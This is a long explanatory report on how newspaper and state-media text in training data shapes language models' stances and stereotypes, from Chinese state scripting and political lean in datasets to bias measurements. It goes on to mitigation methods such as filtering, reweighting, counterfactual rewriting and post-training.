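Some of this text may have come from sources other than newspapers. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official language explains the matches more often than the reprinting of scripted articles does. A machine manufacturer, for example, could have taken a slogan from a speech or a regulation. The match rate is therefore a better measure of the reach of the state's wording than of the reach of the press.

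Commercial developers may train their models on different text, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. The researchers chose the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and counted the rest as memorised if the model's version differed from the original by less than 40 percent of its characters. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-media phrases, at least as many as of the other web phrases.

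The models almost certainly learned the state phrases from their training text rather than guessing the endings. Official slogans are formulaic, but the web phrases, which included many copyright notices and disclaimers, were easier to guess. In a sample of 9.5 million documents, 44 percent of the web openings had only one continuation, compared with 6 percent of the state openings. The models may have learned the state phrases from pages that quoted the slogans rather than from newspapers.

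### Separating framing from topic

For the third study, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. They made three versions, each with a different kind of Chinese document:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- random web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed.

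The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and gave every copy the same short post-training, mostly in English. Each copy then answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China. Choosing the copy's answer 50 percent of the time would mean no difference.

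All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. When the researchers asked the final versions whether China is an autocracy, the one trained on web pages answered yes. The one trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

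However, single answers can mislead. Asked whether China's local elections are fair, the version trained on unscripted news mentioned possible government influence on the results. The version trained on web pages called the elections fair and described a multi-party system that does not exist.

The unscripted articles let this experiment isolate framing better than a comparison of two outlets could. A model trained on Fox News and one trained on the *New Yorker* may differ because the outlets report different events. In this experiment, both sets of articles came from the same pool of 46 Chinese newspapers, had the same mix of years, lengths and broad topics, and went through the same system of censorship. The main difference was whether the government or the newspapers had written them.

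The matching was coarse, though, because a program sorted the articles only into broad categories such as "business and finance" or "local politics". A scripted article about a party congress could be matched with an unscripted one about a new bus route, and the researchers acknowledge that some differences in topic remain. Scripted articles also repeat the same phrases more often, which makes them easier for a model to learn. The extra effect of the scripted articles therefore combines framing, finer choices of subject and repetition, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

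A similar experiment could test how models describe teenagers. Researchers could collect crime reports from one group of newspapers and separate those that closely follow a police press release from those that reporters wrote themselves. If two models, each trained on one of these sets, described teenagers differently, framing would be a more likely cause than it is when the sets come from different outlets.

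The main result is more convincing because it also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, and when GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing two. But the effect was weaker when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Commercial models receive far more post-training than these models did, in many languages, so the effect of their pretraining text may also be weaker. Training on the news articles last probably exaggerates their effect, as in the single-outlet experiments.

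### From a small model to commercial ones

The scripted articles had the strongest effect when questions were asked in Chinese, including in traditional characters, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. These languages share some written characters with simplified Chinese, so they also share some of the model's tokens. The effect was smaller in English. If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in the same way, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

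To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know the original language of each answer, then chose the more favourable one in each pair. On average, 75.3 percent of them chose the answer originally in Chinese. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

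The 52.8 percent figure combines some questions on which the Chinese answer was clearly more favourable with others on which it was clearly less favourable. In a larger test with AI models as judges, Chinese answers also tended to be more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but not to the United States or Britain. This fits the claim that the models absorbed the outlook of Chinese state media, since a general tendency to be polite in Chinese would have made answers about every country more favourable.

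In the same test, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for the larger GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. These are versions from 2024. Larger models memorise more of their training text, which may explain the pattern, but the models also differed in ways other than size.

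The fifth study used real questions, because people might never ask a chatbot whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. The researchers took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The researchers also estimated that only 1.7 percent of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics. In nearly half of a small sample of these, the user asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, while in about 30 percent the user asked for information or an opinion. The written pieces could be another way for a model's wording to return to the web, though the researchers did not track what happened to them.

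### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case because its government controls the media tightly. The last study therefore covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. When a language is spoken mostly in one country, that country's press probably supplies much of the text in it about the country's politics. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models, in English and in the national language, about each country's leaders and institutions. They compared the results with a press freedom index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

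In countries with a less free press, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or less so. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so these languages don't simply make a model's answers more favourable to every government.

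But countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer, and less of the text in their languages may come from ordinary people writing online. Their citizens may praise the government because they are afraid or because they mean it. Any of these could affect a model's answers, and 37 countries are too few to separate their effects with much confidence. Only ten of the 37 fell into the index's two worst categories.

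Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution influences models most when it produces a lot of text on a subject, uses consistent phrasing, and writes in a language that is rare in training text and mostly confined to one country. In a smaller test on vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health authorities also influence models in this way. English coverage of teenagers is plentiful, but its phrasing varies and English is the most common language in most training text. Press coverage of migrants in a language such as Icelandic could have more influence on how a model describes them in that language.

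### Rival explanations and newer models

Chinese citizens may write more favourably about China than English speakers do, even without state direction. Waight and colleagues recognise this as the main difficulty in comparing languages. In their experiment, training Llama 2 on random Chinese web pages made it more favourable to the government, even though they had removed pages that resembled state-coordinated media. Some of the gap between languages must therefore come from Chinese text in general. But censorship prevents people from freely publishing criticism, so the random pages aren't a sample of what people would write without state control.

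English isn't a neutral standard either. The blog flyingpenguin objected that the same reasoning applies to American national narratives in English-language sources, such as flattering accounts of George Washington. The objection is fair, because a gap between the Chinese and English answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth. In the 37-country study, the researchers repeated the comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English, and the pattern held except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. English alone therefore probably didn't produce the result, but this doesn't show that any of the three languages is neutral.

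The researchers also concede that they measured only part of the state's influence and can't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They don't present any of the six studies as decisive on its own, but argue that state control of the media best explains all of them together. Their case is strong for text the state has scripted or standardised but weaker for the press in general, because the country comparison has the widest coverage but does the least to rule out other causes.

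A chatbot can also pick up state media after training, by searching the web. The news-rating company NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots and found that eight were much more likely to repeat falsehoods in Mandarin than in English. In one case, Mistral's chatbot wrongly confirmed in Mandarin that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues in a memo (FDD, 2026) that chatbots often send users to state media because many Western newspapers charge for access and state media don't.

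Changing a search engine's results could fix an error that a chatbot picked up from a retrieved article, but an association learned in pretraining would remain. Waight and colleagues mostly tested named versions of the models and also found memorised phrases, so web search is unlikely to explain their results. But someone who sees a hostile description of migrants in an ordinary chatbot's answer can't tell from the answer alone whether the description came from the model's training or from an article the chatbot had just retrieved.

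Most of the models in the *Nature* paper were old by the time it appeared, so the team repeated three of the studies on newer ones and reports on the project's website that the main results hold. According to the site's *Cross-National Audit* page, newer models still give more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

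The method changed, so the results are difficult to compare exactly with the paper's. The new analysis leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which the paper had included. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5 percent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6 percent, and the questions it refused were probably not a random sample. The panel of six AI judges also included some of the models under test.

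A similar problem affects the memorisation results. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. However, the researchers told the new models to continue the text without commentary and allowed them longer answers, while they kept the old models' original answers, so these changes may explain some of the increase. The comparison between state phrases and ordinary web phrases is safer, because each model completed both under the same conditions. The models still completed more of the state phrases.

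### Political leanings in six datasets

State-coordinated media is unusually easy to recognise. Political leanings in the rest of the web are harder to identify and come from many writers who don't coordinate with each other. Ceron and colleagues measured these leanings in the training datasets of three families of open models, in a study first released in 2025 and revised in 2026.

They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The first four datasets in the table are for pretraining, and the last two are for post-training. One of the post-training datasets is used to teach Olmo 3 to follow instructions, and the other to teach it which of two answers people prefer.

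| Dataset | Model | Left-leaning (percent) | Right-leaning (percent) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Instruction examples | Olmo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Preference examples | Olmo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

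In every dataset, more than 90 percent of the documents were neutral and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, though the exact ratio depends on the classifier. Its instructions gave "death tax" as an example of right-leaning language and "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language. Because "estate tax" is the tax's official name, the classifier may have counted some neutral documents as left-leaning. But when the researchers tested it on news articles that experts had labelled, it found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles and only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, an error that would make the measured imbalance smaller than the true one.

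In an appendix, the researchers checked the imbalance without a classifier by counting documents from well-known American news outlets. They called an outlet left-leaning if experts had labelled more of its articles left than right in an earlier dataset. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09 percent of the documents in Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20 percent. The figures were 1.34 and 0.22 percent in RefinedWeb, and 0.10 and 0.02 percent in Dolmino 3.

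This check is weaker than it looks because 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, left-leaning outlets would have supplied 79 percent of them. The actual shares were 80 percent in Dolmino 3, 85 percent in Dolma 3 and 86 percent in RefinedWeb. The imbalance therefore comes mostly from the list having more left-leaning outlets, and much less from how many documents each outlet supplied. The appendix also does not make clear whether the count covers all the outlets' articles or only the politically slanted ones.

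About 6 percent of the documents in Dolma 3 had a political leaning, but the outlets on the list supplied only about 1.3 percent of all its documents. Much of the political text must therefore come from other sources, such as smaller news sites, blogs and campaign groups. Ceron and colleagues did not measure how much of a model's stance comes from news.

### Migration, policing and minority rights

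The researchers also measured whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the dataset's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O},$$

which runs from −1 (all oppose) to 1 (all support). Three of the policies have a bearing on social groups. "Liberal society" covers minority protections, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights; "law and order" covers policing and criminal justice; and "restrictive migration policy" covers border control and deportation. The table gives the counts for two of the datasets.

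| Policy | RefinedWeb, support | RefinedWeb, oppose | Stance | The Pile, support | The Pile, oppose | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | 2,697 | 887 | 0.51 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | 459 | 533 | −0.07 |

Documents in favour of minority rights outnumber those against by about three to one. Left-leaning documents focus particularly on racial and LGBTQ minorities and the representation of women in the media, while right-leaning ones focus more on Christianity, gun laws and the police. A model may therefore learn about gay people mainly from their supporters, and about police officers from a more even mixture of views. These differences reflect selection as well as framing, since each side chooses whom to write about.

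On migration, the training documents were almost evenly divided. Falcon 2 leaned against restrictions, and its training text leaned slightly the same way. Pythia leaned slightly towards restrictions, although its text had almost the same balance. Pythia gave many invalid answers, so its result is less reliable. Still, counting documents for and against a policy was not enough to predict which way a model would lean.

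Results on law and order were weak in most of the models. Ceron and colleagues also call it the weakest issue in the training data, but in their counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile, the lean is even smaller on migration.

The study measured only stances on policy, which don't show how the people affected are portrayed. A newspaper can oppose deportation and still present migrants only as victims, without jobs or opinions of their own. Another can support tighter borders and describe migrants who have already arrived as hard-working neighbours. A model could learn the first newspaper's opposition to deportation along with its picture of migrants as helpless.

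### Why a correlation of 0.88 doesn't show cause

To measure the models' own stances, the researchers used 239 statements from online voting guides in seven European countries, such as one calling for free childcare on at least three days a week. They varied the wording and the instructions and collected 2,160 answers to each statement. Then they compared each model's stances on the eight policies with those in its training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of models and datasets, five of which involved versions of Olmo 3.

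Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy, so the uncertainty is large. For Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, the correlation was also 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile, it was 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so that result is compatible with no relationship.

The choice of policies also makes a high correlation likely. Supporting four of them is left-leaning, and supporting the other four is right-leaning. A model that took the left-leaning side on all eight with equal strength, scoring 1 on the first four and −1 on the others, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb's stances, higher than Falcon 2's 0.88. Falcon 2's result therefore shows little more than that the model and the data both lean left. It doesn't show that the model learned how strongly its training text supports each policy.

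Nor can the correlation identify the dataset a model learned from. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997 with each other. If $r_{12}$ is that figure and $r_{23}$ is the correlation between RefinedWeb and Falcon 2, the correlation $r_{13}$ between the Pile and Falcon 2 must lie within

$$r_{12}r_{23}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}.$$

With 0.997 and 0.88, this gives a range of 0.84 to 0.91. Falcon 2 would match the Pile about as well as it matches RefinedWeb, even though its developers did not train it on the Pile.

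Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't establish causation. The continued pretraining of Llama 2 is better evidence about causation, because the researchers in that experiment changed the training text themselves.

### What post-training adds

Political documents made up about 2.5 percent of the post-training data, compared with 5.4 percent of the pretraining data, but those in the post-training data leaned further left. The instruction examples had a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of the eight policies, including minority rights and migration. The preference examples had a stronger stance on three, including minority rights and law and order.

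Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction on these policies before post-training. Its base model gave weaker and less consistent answers, partly because base models are bad at following instructions. Post-training may therefore have strengthened these stances or made them easier to measure.

The instruction examples also deal directly with social groups. One of the most common topics among the politically slanted examples has characteristic words including "stereotypes", "inclusive", "discrimination" and "respect". When a finished chatbot describes Muslims or women respectfully, it may be drawing on examples like these, even if its base model learned a very different picture from the press.

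## Can the inherited picture be removed?

A developer who doesn't want a model to repeat the press's picture of teenagers or Muslims can change the text the model learns from, but only before an expensive training run. Training the finished model further costs much less, and chatbot developers already do it. Both approaches have measurable effects, but a chatbot's polite answers can make them look more effective than they are.

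### Deleting text or giving it less weight

Deleting unwanted text can strengthen the associations that remain. In the invented example from the start, ten newspaper sentences and ten diary sentences began "The teenager". Suppose a developer deletes the four newspaper sentences in which the teenager died. The probability of "died" falls from 0.20 to zero. But the four thefts are now out of 16 sentences instead of 20, so the probability of "stole" rises from 0.20 to 0.25, which links teenagers more strongly with crime.

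Developers mostly filter for offensive language. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four such filters on English pages from Common Crawl, including the word list used to filter C4. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, this list flagged 76.8 percent of those about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). These figures leave out sentences that passed every filter, so they don't show what share of all writing about either group the list would delete. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences about cisgender people, so the choice of filter affects which groups lose text.

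Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and considered the possible harm of both removing and keeping each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that the filters flagged. One sentence they wanted to keep described a drag queen apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the percentage doesn't describe the web as a whole.

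Filters like these also leave most of the press's picture of social groups in place. A careful report of a stabbing contains no slurs, so they let it through. Feng and colleagues removed hateful text before training their partisan models, and the models still differed.

A filter aimed at the association itself would have to delete accurate journalism. Brunet and colleagues reversed an embedding's link between science and men by removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, but some of these were ordinary obituaries of astronomers. The link between Muslims and violence would be a harder case, because reports of attacks on Muslims also put "Muslim" near "attack". A model trained without such reports might write fewer violent stories, but it would know less about crimes against Muslims and might be worse at recognising threats to them. This is a prediction rather than a measured result. The closest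 evidence comes from Longpre and colleagues (2024), who, according to Stranisci and colleagues, found that filtering out toxic text made unsafe output rarer but lowered benchmark scores.

Reweighting keeps every article but makes some count for less. If a newspaper supplies a share $\lambda$ of the sentences about a group, and each of its sentences gets a weight $w$, its share becomes

$$\lambda'=\frac{w\lambda}{w\lambda+1-\lambda}.$$

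In the equal mixture, giving the newspaper a weight of 1/9 cuts its share from 50 to 10 percent, and "died" falls from 0.20 to 0.04. But "won" also falls, from 0.10 to 0.02, because the weight reduces reports of medals and scholarships as much as reports of deaths. Fan and colleagues' models did about as well on general-knowledge tests when trained without news publishers' text, so giving news less weight might do little harm to performance. Whether it would improve a model's picture of any group is still an open question.

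### Rewriting text so that groups swap places

A developer can also keep a story and change whom it is about. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, had crowd workers rewrite 98,583 passages so that someone's gender, race or age changed. They used these examples to train a program that could rewrite a whole corpus. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a passage of 256 tokens and find the words that indicate a person's gender, race or age.
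2. Pick one of these words, and a new group, at random.
3. Have the program rewrite the passage for the new group, including the names and pronouns that refer to the same person.
4. Put the new passage in place of the old one, so that the corpus stays the same size.

"Women like shopping" might become "men like shopping". A passage about Queen Victoria, who had to live with her mother until she married, became one about a King Victor who had to live with his mother.

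The team rewrote RoBERTa's training text, nearly half of which was news, and trained a model, FairBERTa, on the result. They also trained a version on a smaller corpus of books and Wikipedia. The table compares models trained on the original and rewritten text. "Unequal treatment" is the percentage of pairs of descriptions, such as two ages, for which the model gave significantly different probabilities to otherwise identical sentences. "Stereotype preferred" is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gave the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 is ideal.

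| Measure (percent) | Books and Wikipedia, original | Books and Wikipedia, rewritten | Full corpus, original | Full corpus, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Unequal treatment, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Unequal treatment, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Stereotype preferred, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Stereotype preferred, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
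| Stereotype preferred, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| WEAT-style tests that found bias | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

Gender bias fell on both measures in both corpora. The results for race were mixed, and for age the two measures gave conflicting results in both corpora. The rewriting did not make the models worse at other tasks. Across six language tasks, FairBERTa averaged 84.7 and the original RoBERTa averaged 84.3.

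The method would do little for the groups that matter most here. It classes everyone under 18 as a child, with no separate category for teenagers, and it doesn't change religion at all. Swapping also doesn't change which events get into the news. If it worked perfectly, stabbing reports would be about teenagers no more often than about pensioners, but the corpus would contain as many stabbings as before, so people of every age would seem to live violent lives.

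Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure produces false history, and say it may not suit tasks that depend on real facts, such as detecting misinformation. The procedure also weakens every association with a group, including harmless and true ones. It would badly distort reports of discrimination, since an article about a firm that underpaid women could become one about a firm that underpaid men.

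In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026) address the related problem that simple swaps ignore the social context of the original sentence. They add context to the swapped text and discard rewrites that score poorly under the model itself. In their tests on smaller models, this reduced gender bias without making the models worse at predicting text.

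### Learning from the group itself

Wolfe and colleagues asked the teenagers in their study whether AI should learn about teenagers from teenagers rather than from the media. Most said it should, though the question's wording may have encouraged that answer. One participant blamed the media's business model for how it portrays any group. Another suggested that AI could search its past chats with teenagers for shared interests, an idea the researchers think could raise ethical concerns.

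The American and Nepalese participants wanted AI to describe teenagers differently. Nine of the 13 Americans stressed that teenagers vary, and one asked for both good and bad examples, such as teenagers being rebellious but also innovative. Ten of the 18 Nepalese participants listed good qualities for the AI to mention, such as creativity and confidence. A developer could not fully satisfy both groups with one description.

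The researchers did not train a model on teenagers' writing, so the proposal is untested. It would also need different quality filters, because the filter used for GPT-3 gave lower scores to student journalism that used "I". Some teenagers would probably also describe themselves in the terms that newspapers use. Wolfe and colleagues cite research in which younger teenagers' belief in stereotypes about their age group contributed to behaviour problems.

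### Does a cleaner model stay clean?

Companies often adapt a pretrained model to one task by training it on labelled examples. If biases from pretraining carried over, removing them from the pretrained model once would help every later user. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this with RoBERTa on two tasks in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. One task was to guess people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed, and the other was to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

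Before this training, the researchers altered RoBERTa by removing bias from its embeddings, adding random noise, or skipping pretraining altogether. None of these changes made much difference to the finished classifiers. However strongly the researchers debiased the model, it was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly when the biography had originally used "he" as when it had used "she".

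The labelled examples explained far more of the bias. Balancing them, with as many male nurses as female ones, had almost no effect on the pretrained model. Steed and colleagues point out that changing the numbers doesn't change the context in which words appear. In this report's terms, balancing corrects the selection of people but not the framing.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more hopeful result. Its method first trains a model to reduce bias on one or more tasks, then trains it normally for a new task. Some of the reduction in bias carried over to the new task. This training changes the model more deeply than adjusting its embeddings does, which may explain the difference.

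Both studies concern classifiers, but people usually adapt a chatbot by writing instructions in a prompt. This provides no labelled examples to outweigh what the chatbot learned earlier, so its biases can carry over.

### Better words, same associations

Post-training can greatly improve what a model says about a group when the group is named. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models without naming the group. They gave models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and the same tweets in standard American English, and had them predict what the writer was like. Unpaired tweets produced similar results.

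The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human ratings of its answers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans and with African American English.

| Model | African Americans, named directly | Writers of African American English |
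|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

The training made the models' direct descriptions of the group flattering but did not significantly change how negative their associations with the dialect were. Larger models understood the dialect better and were less prejudiced when someone named the group, but they were more prejudiced against the dialect.

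The dialect also affected the models' decisions. When the only evidence in an imaginary trial was something the defendant had written, the models convicted in 68.7 percent of cases with African American English and 62.1 percent with standard English. They sentenced defendants who had committed murder to death in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8 percent with standard English. The test was artificial, but differences of five to seven percentage points would be unacceptable in a real court.

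Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filter out and train against the racism they know about, but have no such measures for prejudice against dialect. They attribute this prejudice to web text, including mocking imitations of the dialect, so newspapers are probably not its main source. But a stereotype from the press could survive in the same way, much as the link between violence and Muslim names persisted in InstructGPT.

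*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* found a similar split for Black girls. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate girls on traits such as maturity and defiance, it gave Black girls lower scores than white girls, the reverse of the usual prejudice. They then gave it pairs of names, such as Erin and Latasha, told it that both girls were acting out, and asked it to invent a profile for each girl and assign a suspension and a detention. The share of Black girls who got the harsher punishment was 16 percentage points higher than the share of white girls. If exactly one girl in each pair was suspended, that gap means it was the Black girl in 58 percent of pairs.

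GPT-4o was also more likely to assume that the Black girl had kissed her date or needed a test for sexually transmitted infections. It showed no bias when deciding which girl had committed a crime, perhaps because developers had worked harder on bias in criminal justice. In *Aligned Generative Models Exhibit Adultification Bias*, Castleman and Korolova stress that newer and larger models aren't necessarily better. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no significant bias against Black girls in any of these scenarios.

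Image generators varied more. When the researchers asked for an 18-year-old, human judges thought the Black girls in pictures from Meta's model looked 2.2 years older than the white girls. The gap was 3.5 years for Playground, while FLUX showed no significant gap at any age.

### Newer tests and newer safeguards

Those chatbot results come from models released by 2024, and evidence on the flagship assistants of late 2026 is scarce. Recent work shows other ways a stereotype can return. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B relied more on stereotypes when a text contained mistakes typical of language learners. Further training on text with such mistakes prevented the increase on one test and reduced it on another, even though the correct answers were the same as in ordinary training. The proposed explanation is that the model falls back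 on stereotypes when it doesn't understand the text. If so, a migrant who writes imperfect English may get more stereotyped answers than a native speaker.

Whether a method appears to reduce bias can also depend on the test. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) examines a privacy technique that limits how much any one training example can affect a model. The technique reduced stereotypes in tests that compared the probabilities of sentences, but not consistently in tests where the models wrote text or answered questions. A developer who compared only sentence probabilities could therefore report an improvement that users never notice.

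Many assistants also have guardrails, separate models that block unsafe prompts or answers. A guardrail can block a stereotype without changing what the assistant has learned, and it can also block mentions of the group. The three guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues tested flagged sentences about transgender people roughly one and a half times as often as sentences about cisgender people.

### Which stage of training matters more?

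In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and later training on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as the framing effect from Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment. They tested 32 biases, only one of which was stereotyping, so the results are indirect evidence about how models picture social groups.

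In one experiment, researchers trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each three times on its own instruction examples and three times on the other's. They then grouped the resulting models by pretraining and by instruction examples, and scored how well each grouping separated the models by their biases. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are completely separate. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, and grouping by instruction examples scored 0.028. Pretraining mattered more, though both scores are low. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

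However, OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in training text, so the result doesn't show that the text was responsible. Further training also had a larger effect than these scores suggest. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort reasoning, both base models scored close to zero, but after their original instruction training, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to intervene during pretraining, while Steed and colleagues advise them to focus on the later data. The two results are compatible if later training has most influence on the subjects it covers. Steed's biographies dealt directly with gender and work, whereas general instruction examples contain little about most cognitive biases. In that case, post-training data about discrimination, like Olmo 3's, could improve a chatbot's answers on that subject but leave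 its stories about teenagers at parties largely unchanged.

### What would a fair picture be?

Researchers also disagree about whether a model should match the world or treat women and men evenly. If nine in ten nurses are women, no model can be trained to do both, because the first goal requires it to call a nurse "she" in 90 percent of its stories and the second in 50 percent.

The case for matching the world is that people ask models factual questions, and statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Some researchers call the loss of accuracy from ignoring them a "factuality tax". For example, image generators built to show more diversity have produced groups of people that could not have existed. But accurate statistics can reflect past discrimination, and a model that associates surgeons with men may fail to recognize that a woman is one. There are also no statistics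 for many claims about groups, such as that teenagers are sullen.

A group's own account can supply what statistics and newspapers leave out. Using it also gives some influence to people who have little say over how the news covers them. One Nepalese participant wanted AI to represent teenagers as they are "rather than what other[s] think of them". But it is hard to decide who speaks for a group whose members disagree, and people may leave out what embarrasses them.

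Even treatment avoids the need to decide what a group is really like. Qian and colleagues measure it by swapping the group in a passage and counting how often a model's decision changes:

$$F=\frac{\text{decisions that change}}{\text{all decisions}}.$$

A classifier should give a restaurant review the same label whether the owner is called Sue or Yitong. After swaps like this, the original RoBERTa changed 4.66 percent of its decisions on average across five tasks, while a FairBERTa that was also fine-tuned on rewritten examples changed 3.19 percent.

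But the group sometimes matters. Some definitions of hate speech require the target to be a minority, so a hateful message about women may no longer qualify when it is changed to be about men. A model can also treat everyone equally badly. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, the two image generators with no consistent racial gap in how revealing girls' clothes were, tended to draw more revealing clothes for girls of both races.

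The right standard depends on what the model is doing. When a school decides how to punish two girls for the same behaviour, it should clearly treat them equally, because it cannot learn what Latasha did from statistics about Black girls. When a model describes a teenager's day, the statistics and teenagers' own accounts mostly agree, and both support replacing many of the violent endings with ordinary events such as lunch and homework. They conflict when a group prefers not to mention a problem that appears in the statistics. A model answering a factual question should then follow the statistics, even if that disappoints the participants who wanted only good qualities mentioned.

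## Why is it hard to blame a bias on a particular source?

Several explanations usually fit the same bias. A model might link women with clerical work because newspapers do, because novels do, because most clerks are women, or because of how the developer built the model. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations, but no single experiment rules out all of them. If developers knew exactly where a bias came from, they could give that source less weight and leave the rest of the corpus alone.

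### Telling distortion from accurate reporting

If newspapers and a model both describe clerks as mostly women, both may be right. An outside benchmark, such as a census, can show whether they are. *Gender bias in machine learning* compares references to men and women in 43,368 texts with official labour statistics. For managers, the two did not differ significantly. Most clerical support workers are women, but the texts referred to men in these jobs far more often than their share of the workforce would predict, with an odds ratio of 10.88. This is the number of men per woman in the texts divided by the number of men per woman in the workforce. For a hypothetical office with one man for every four women, texts with that odds ratio would mention about 2.7 men for every woman.

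A benchmark can show that a model's description is wrong, but not where the mistake came from. Even an accurate description may reflect the press's influence. A model that correctly treats most nurses as women may have learned this from newspapers, since it has no direct experience of nurses. Mistakes that a model shares with newspapers are therefore better evidence of influence than facts they share. A researcher can check whether a newspaper and a model are wrong about the same jobs. Garg and colleagues made a similar comparison between embeddings and people's opinions.

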